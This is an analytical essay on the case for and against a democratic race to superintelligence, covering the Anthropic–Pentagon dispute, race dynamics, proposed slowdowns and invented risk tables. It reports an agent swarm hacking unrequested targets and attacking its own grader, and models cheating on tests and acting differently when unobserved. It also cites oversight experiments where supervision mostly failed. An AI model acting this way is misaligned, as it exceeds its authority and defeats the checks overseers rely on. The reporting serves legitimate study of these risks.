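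On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to comply. Otherwise, he would either declare it a national security risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws.

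The government has a good argument, based on the same principle as Popper's. Voters chose the president and can replace his party, but nobody elected Amodei. Salcedo (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, quoted a spokesman saying the Pentagon would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that the country's surveillance laws had already been through the democratic process, according to Breaking Defense (2026). He told DefenseScoop that he wanted guardrails, but ones that suited an army. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

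Michael also had practical worries. He said Anthropic had suggested that officers could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, and that this would be a poor way to fight a war. He feared that the company might alter or disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or see how the Pentagon was using it. It had also offered to help the government switch to another supplier.

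Judges have disagreed about the result. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from anyone it liked, but found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's official case for the designation was a four-page memo, and it had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat.

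In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. He held that the law covers a supplier that could deny the use of its product, even with good motives, and that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. In her dissent, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same treatment. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department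 of War* listed as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon is right that a company's terms of service are a bad place to settle what an army may do. Voters can't change them, and the company could drop them at any time. Anthropic's record is also open to question. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that the company supplies Claude through Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. Congress would be a better judge than either side, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* suggests, but it had not settled either question when the dispute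 began.

The punishment is harder to defend. The government could have got what it said it wanted by changing suppliers. Instead it tried to cut Anthropic off from its other customers, which gave every AI company a reason not to refuse the government, and the safeguards Davidson and his co-authors propose depend on companies being able to refuse. On the other hand, Anthropic could challenge the government in ways that a Chinese company that defied its army could not. It sued the military, winning one case and losing another, and kept criticising the government throughout.

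### Is a permanent democratic lead a form of lock-in?

Aschenbrenner's uncertainty about the right values is a reason not to give anyone permanent power, including the United States. Yet a lead that protects the world from autocracies must last as long as they remain dangerous. Amodei mentions the stronger possibility that autocracy could become as unworkable after powerful AI as feudalism did after the industrial revolution, leaving democracy as the only acceptable form of government. If a coalition of democratic countries enforced democracy on everyone, it would lock in a political system for the whole world.

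Supporters can answer that a permanent democracy would be an unusual kind of lock-in, because people could change their leaders, laws and customs, and only their right to do so would be fixed. Deutsch's principle would allow that. But the argument doesn't justify permanent military supremacy, because the coalition's members could vote for whatever they liked while everyone else lived with the results.

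Democracies could make their lead temporary, using it to build defences against AI attacks and agree on rules with their rivals before letting them catch up. The length of the lead matters because the risk of abuse accumulates. Suppose that in each four-year term there is a 1 percent chance that a president with a decisive advantage would use it to make himself impossible to remove. The chance of this happening would be about 2 percent over two terms and about 22 percent over a century.

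Ensuring that temporary power ends is hard, though. The Roman republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and for centuries they stepped down. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. A government with a decisive advantage could also easily argue that the emergency was not over, since its rivals would be waiting for its lead to end. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" is hard to reconcile with giving up the lead at all.

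Another answer is to share control. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Forethought researchers Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill take as their model the organisation that built the first worldwide satellite network. The United States created Intelsat with its allies in 1964 and began with 61 percent of the votes, but a permanent agreement later capped any country's share at 40 percent. A similar joint AI project could keep America in the lead at first while preventing any one government from using the system alone.

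Suppose three democracies each have a 10 percent chance of falling under a leader who would abuse superintelligence. If one of them alone controls it, the risk of abuse is 10 percent. If using it requires the consent of two, and the three chances are independent, the risk falls to 2.8 percent. But the chances may not be independent. Nord and colleagues find democracy declining at the same time in the United States, Britain and seven members of the European Union, so the partners might fail together. Sharing control among democracies would also not give people elsewhere a say.

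Democracies could also bind themselves by law. Amodei would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent governments from abusing AI. Germany went further after 1945. Its constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, however large the majority in favour. The drafters, who had seen the Nazis dismantle a democracy that lacked this safeguard, locked in these principles deliberately.

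Laws need people to enforce them, and a government with robot police would need fewer people. Davidson and his co-authors would therefore design military AI to refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious officer would. The Pentagon could hardly object in principle, since it asked only for lawful uses of Claude. It would object, with good reason, to letting a company decide what was lawful. But military AI that accepted the president's judgment of what was lawful would not protect against illegal orders from the president.

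Democracies can also put the wrong things beyond the reach of voters. For twenty years, the American constitution barred amendments to the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves.

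## Does racing for a lead reduce the danger?

Even a democracy that would never abuse superintelligence could lose control of it. Supporters of a democratic lead see this as another reason to stay ahead, because a developer with time to spare can stop and repair a system that misbehaves. Critics reply that the effort to get ahead would use up that time.

### How a lead could buy safety

Aschenbrenner expects the most dangerous period to be the year or so in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Developers now control how models behave partly by having people judge their answers, and people cannot judge work they don't understand. Engineers would have to invent new methods, relying largely on AI's help, while the systems they were trying to control kept changing.

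Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead would leave room for a six-month pause after an alarming test, but a two-month lead would not. A developer only two months ahead would have to continue with a system it didn't understand or let a rival pass it, and the rival might not stop either. Aschenbrenner would rather rely on a lead than on a treaty, which he expects to break down in this same period.

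In September 2026 Amodei explained how developers could use the time. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes that an extra year or two spent on *alignment*, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers who catch a model cheating on its tests could trace the habit back through its training, change the training, and check that the model still behaves well when nothing indicates that it is being watched. If they were in a hurry, they might only penalise the kind of cheating they had noticed.

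A national lead does not give each company the same room to slow down, though. If America is two years ahead of China but Anthropic is only two months ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic cannot stop for six months without falling behind OpenAI. Aschenbrenner expects the government to solve this by bringing the leading labs into a single national project, which would also give very few people control of superintelligence.

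### Can anyone win the race?

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark objects that a race is worth winning only if the winner can control what it builds. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the race to superintelligence a "suicide race" because everyone loses if anyone, in any country, builds a system that nobody can control. He thinks researchers are closer to building superintelligence than to knowing how to control it.

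Tegmark and his colleagues later measured part of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). Many developers hope that trusted AI systems can supervise slightly stronger ones, which can then supervise stronger ones still. The researchers tested this in four games, with a skill gap equivalent to 400 chess rating points, at which the stronger player scores about ten points for every one the weaker player gets. Supervision succeeded in about half of the trials in a debating game and 9 to 14 percent in the other three. The games are much simpler than a real laboratory, and better methods may exist, but nobody has shown that they do.

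An example from outside the laboratory came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked into targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them. No one was hurt. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He says less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

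Amodei still thinks a careful developer can win. In November he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, and wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The disagreement is largely about how long the safety work will take. A year's lead could prevent a disaster if alignment needs six more months than a race would allow. If it needs twenty more years, no plausible lead is long enough, and Tegmark is right that it doesn't matter who is in front.

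Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Competition also affects how careful developers are. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses how much care to take, and taking less makes it faster. If the team that finishes first has been careless, it may cause a disaster. In their model, the danger can grow when there are more teams and when each team thinks a rival's victory would be worse. Advocates of a democratic lead tell American developers that a Chinese victory would be about as bad as anything could be. A developer who believes this has reason to accept a higher risk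 of disaster in order to win.

Tegmark would have the United States and China each set national safety standards for AI, as governments do for medicines and aircraft, and license a system only if its makers can show that they control it. He thinks each government would do this out of self-interest, since neither wants its own companies to build something that could overthrow it. The two countries could still compete to build useful, controllable tools, such as AI that finds new drugs.

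### Do the reasons for racing also make it self-defeating?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford accept the premises of the case for racing. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They then ask what such governments would do.

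A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage would see the rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the datacentres before the project was finished, or it might steal the results. That leaves the leader with a dilemma. If spies can get in, the rival keeps up and the lead disappears, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid a serious risk of war, and each of them undermines the case for racing:

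- The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it.
- The leader might keep its progress secret, but this would be very hard, because a project of that size uses enormous amounts of electricity and equipment.
- The rival might believe it could still win, but it would believe this only in a close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

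If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous. An AI that could overpower every army could overpower the army of the country that built it. To pull so far ahead before anyone could copy it, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving its makers little time to develop new ways of controlling it. The few people in charge of it would also have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals.

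Proponents can reply that racing may be safer than holding back despite these dangers, but that comparison has to count all the dangers of racing. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of an American superintelligence if they race, and a 20 percent chance that China will build a superintelligence if they hold back, which they think would be just as bad for them. Counting only those risks, they would race. If racing also carried an 8 percent chance of war and a 4 percent chance of tyranny at home, the total would be 22 percent and they would do better to hold back.

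The two researchers call the resulting situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each country prefers restraint if the other is restrained but prefers to race if the other races. They illustrate it with made-up scores for how good each outcome is for one country. Their printed table mistakenly swaps the 0 and the 2, so the version below follows their explanation.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
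|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, so even a deeply suspicious government should hold back. This result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which is 2 here. If it were 9, holding back would be better only for a government that thought its rival more likely than not to hold back. If it were more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, which game theorists call a *prisoner's dilemma*.

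Katzke and Futerman place a low value on being the sole winner of the AI race because they expect that outcome to bring war, loss of control or tyranny. Amodei would value it much more because he expects a democratic winner to cure diseases and spread freedom. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

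### Would a rival strike first?

Several nuclear powers have considered destroying a rival's nuclear project, and some have attacked weaker countries to do it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang say they think the same logic applies to superintelligence. They expect states to threaten any rival that tries for a monopoly, first with covert sabotage of its training runs and, if that fails, with cyberattacks or even bombs on its datacentres. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

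They say they are describing a form of deterrence, not recommending attacks. If it worked, neither side would rush to build superintelligence, because each would expect the other to sabotage the attempt. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this would be stable only if countries could see one another's projects clearly and sabotage them. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let in foreign spies. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both want American laboratories to guard their secrets more closely. That would protect the lead from theft, but it would also make it harder for China to tell whether America was about to gain a decisive advantage.

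Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that China would attack. Most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the project, and it would mean risking nuclear war to stop a rival from running computers. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if it became obvious that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry that both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win, because AI is much harder to count than missiles.

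A war is more likely to start in Taiwan than at an American datacentre, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims the island. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. He adds that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Proponents expect a large lead to deter China, and it probably would once America had a decisive advantage. Until then, each sign of a growing lead gives China a stronger reason to act soon.

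### Does talk of a race create one?

Racing makes most sense if China will race whatever America does. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, notes that advocates of racing commonly claim China will. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that American companies and officials have exaggerated the race, and that their story could become true if China's leaders hear it and conclude that they must race too. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term plans for development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

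American technology companies have also used the idea of an AI race with China to fend off regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It gives Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, as an early example of companies using the rivalry this way. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the US government later combined help for American companies pursuing human-level AI with export controls to hold China back. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

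The original Manhattan Project illustrates Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 American investigators had found that Germany had no serious bomb project, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. The finished bomb then persuaded Stalin to speed up the Soviet bomb program.

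Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest when applied to the Chinese government. It is weaker for Chinese companies, several of which say they are aiming for human-level AI and would have commercial reasons to do so even if no American politician had ever mentioned a race. American progress also probably influences China more than American speeches do. If American politicians stopped talking about a race, China's leaders would still notice American companies building more powerful systems.

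### How far can a leader slow down?

*Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that Amodei thought in January that slowing AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on. By September, faster progress and the Hugging Face attack had changed his mind. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law forbids competitors to cooperate. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

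Until China joined, he wanted any slowdown to be "limited by the lead" that American companies held, a condition Bauschard calls the China clause. He thought that if they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that neglected safety would pull ahead.

Suppose America is six months ahead, close to the lower of the recent estimates. If its companies stop completely, China catches up after six months. If they work at half speed, China gains half a month every month and catches up after a year, in which the Americans have done six months' work. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts two years and the Americans do eighteen months' work. In each case they delay their progress by six months in total. A gentler slowdown spreads the same delay over a longer period.

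Six months is much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Using all six would leave the two countries level at the most dangerous moment, when Aschenbrenner thinks a margin matters most. If America kept three months in reserve, it could spend only three on safety. If it spent six months on safety after mistaking a four-month lead for a six-month one, it would end up two months behind.

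A slowdown might use up less of the lead than this, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. *America First*, an essay in the mtslive newsletter, suggests that slowing American laboratories would probably also slow open models elsewhere. Suppose America has a six-month lead, half of China's progress comes from copying, and that half slows in step with American progress. If America goes at half speed, China goes at three-quarters speed and gains a quarter of a month each month. The lead then lasts two years, in which the Americans do one year's work, so the lead has allowed a twelve-month delay. If Chinese companies did no copying, it would allow only six months.

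The September plan therefore also depends on tighter export controls to create more time and on safety rules to make sure companies use it well.

### Anthropic's delay and its critics

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay proposing legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators on their staff. The law would also limit how fast AI improves AI and pace the most advanced development generally. He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Two or three such waits would add up to six months, though people and older models could keep working during them.

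Anthropic had already begun to slow down. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed the start of training its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It planned to use the time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied. It had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on better ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay was a precaution and no security incident had caused it.

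Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's American rivals had not stopped, and the day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models. As long as competitors keep going, Anthropic's delay uses up very little of America's lead over China, but it also does little to delay the arrival of dangerous AI. It can mainly make Anthropic's own model safer and set an example. Amodei calls the effect of setting an example a "race to the top", in which competitors copy safety practices that attract good staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to run both races.

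Some critics think Amodei wants to slow AI down too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls Amodei's plan self-sabotage and agrees with President Trump that "whoever wins AI, wins". He thinks a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open models that everyone else builds on. He says China already leads in open models, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. He thinks Amodei's safety rules would make the US position worse by discouraging American open models, which nobody can recall once they are downloaded.

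Leavy is right that open models conflict with rules that depend on recalling them. But Amodei's plan lets China take the lead only if somebody misjudges the size of that lead, and popular Chinese models give Beijing much less power over other countries than a decisive advantage would. Reaching superintelligence first, as Leavy wants, is also of little use if the winner loses control of it.

Others think Amodei is too hostile to China to make a slowdown work. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of "agitating for an AI Cold War" with the country whose cooperation on safety America needs most. Shultz says Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that his picture of careful American companies is plainly false. OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of worrying behaviour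 by its models. Anthropic has evidence that Chinese laboratories publish few safety tests, but American carelessness weakens the claim that an American lead would be safe.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the head of the winning company should decide how fast the race goes. Amodei partly answers this in his November plan by asking Congress to make the rules.

Hostility has not yet prevented talks. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America and China would set up an AI safety protocol, and that this was possible only because America was ahead. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Beijing publicly dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think it may reconsider if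 Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

### Comparing the risks

Anyone who favours racing has to show that it prevents more harm than it causes. A simple formula makes the comparison explicit. Racing is worthwhile if

*fall in the chance of autocratic lock-in × its harm*

is greater than

*(rise in the chance of loss of control × its harm) + (rise in the chance of war × its harm) + (rise in the chance of abuse by the winner × its harm).*

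The numbers in this example are invented. Harms are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the example assumes that at most one of the four disasters can happen. "Lock-in" here means an autocracy permanently dominating other countries. Permanent repression inside one country would need its own entry.

| Disaster | Harm | Chance without racing | Chance with racing | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
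| Autocratic lock-in | 100 | 10% | 4% | −6.0 |
| Loss of control | 100 | 5% | 8% | +3.0 |
| War between great powers | 30 | 4% | 6% | +0.6 |
| Abuse by the winner | 50 | 2% | 4% | +1.0 |
| Total | | | | −1.4 |

With these numbers, racing reduces the expected harm from 17.2 to 15.8. The chance that one of the four disasters happens rises from 21 to 22 percent, but a worse disaster becomes less likely and some milder ones become more likely.

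Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this result. If racing raised the chance of losing control to 10 percent instead of 8, the expected harm would be 17.8 and racing would be the worse choice. Racing would also be worse if it cut the chance of lock-in only to 6 percent, perhaps because China was unlikely to seek domination until the race provoked it. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to race if they weigh the harms differently. If permanent autocracy is only three-quarters as bad as losing control, racing is slightly worse than not racing.

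The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice when scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote his view that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Others would reply that slavery under the Nazis might have ended, whereas the case for a democratic lead concerns a permanent tyranny. Someone who thinks such a tyranny is as bad as extinction will accept much more risk to prevent it.

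### What are the alternatives?

The same formula can compare other policies. The chances in this table are also invented, and the harms are the same as before.

| Policy | Lock-in | Loss of control | War | Abuse by the winner | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out race | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 15.8 |
| Export controls without acceleration | 7% | 4% | 5% | 3% | 14.0 |
| Mutual limits that hold | 4% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 7.1 |
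| Mutual limits on which one side cheats | 20% | 8% | 6% | 1% | 30.3 |
| Balance of power | 5% | 8% | 8% | 1% | 15.9 |

**Export controls without acceleration** would slow China without speeding up American companies. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, said that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Controls could therefore lengthen the lead without making anyone less careful. But they would reduce the chance of losing control only if American companies spent the extra time on safety, and at present those companies are racing one another. In the example, the policy loses its advantage over an all-out race if the chance of losing control rises from 4 to 6 percent. Controls therefore need to be combined with something like Amodei's domestic speed limits. Controls also give China a reason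 for resentment and may leave it with less to lose from a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories.

Verified mutual limits would do the most good if they worked. In the example, they are better than an all-out race if the chance that both sides keep to them is above about 63 percent, and better than export controls if it is above about 70 percent. Aschenbrenner would put the chance much lower because one side could gain so much by cheating. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think a project to build superintelligence would look very different from ordinary uses of AI and be separate from the wider economy, and countries have successfully verified limits on technologies of that kind.

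The key question is whether others could detect cheating and respond before the cheat gained a decisive advantage. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea when they sought to lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year. If a country could get from the agreed limit to superintelligence in twelve months and inspectors would catch it in three, the others would have nine months to respond. If it needed only two months, it would reach superintelligence before inspectors caught it.

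Limits set well short of superintelligence are therefore much safer than limits just below it. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal only once America is clearly about to win, when cheating would take the least time. But early limits require verification tools that do not yet exist. Leicht and Singer say the science is in its infancy, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures now. Limits on giant training runs would also become harder to enforce if developers learned to make the same progress with far fewer chips.

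**A balance of power** would keep any one country from gaining a decisive advantage, which would reduce the chances of global dictatorship and of abuse by a single winner. But it would not slow AI development, so several countries might each build systems they could not control, and it would not help people overthrow a dictator at home. Its safety also depends on rivals understanding one another's strength. The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe is one way to preserve a balance and might also slow development, but a false alarm could start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

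These policies can overlap. A country could restrict chip sales, pass speed limits for its own companies and use the time to work out how to verify an agreement. This would give up some of the lead to reduce the chance of losing control, and keep the rest in case China refused to cooperate or cheated. Amodei now proposes something close to this, though he would base the size of the slowdown on how far behind China is, while Tegmark would base it on whether anyone can show that the next system is safe. Under Amodei's rule, American companies would carry on even if the safety work needed more time than the lead provides.
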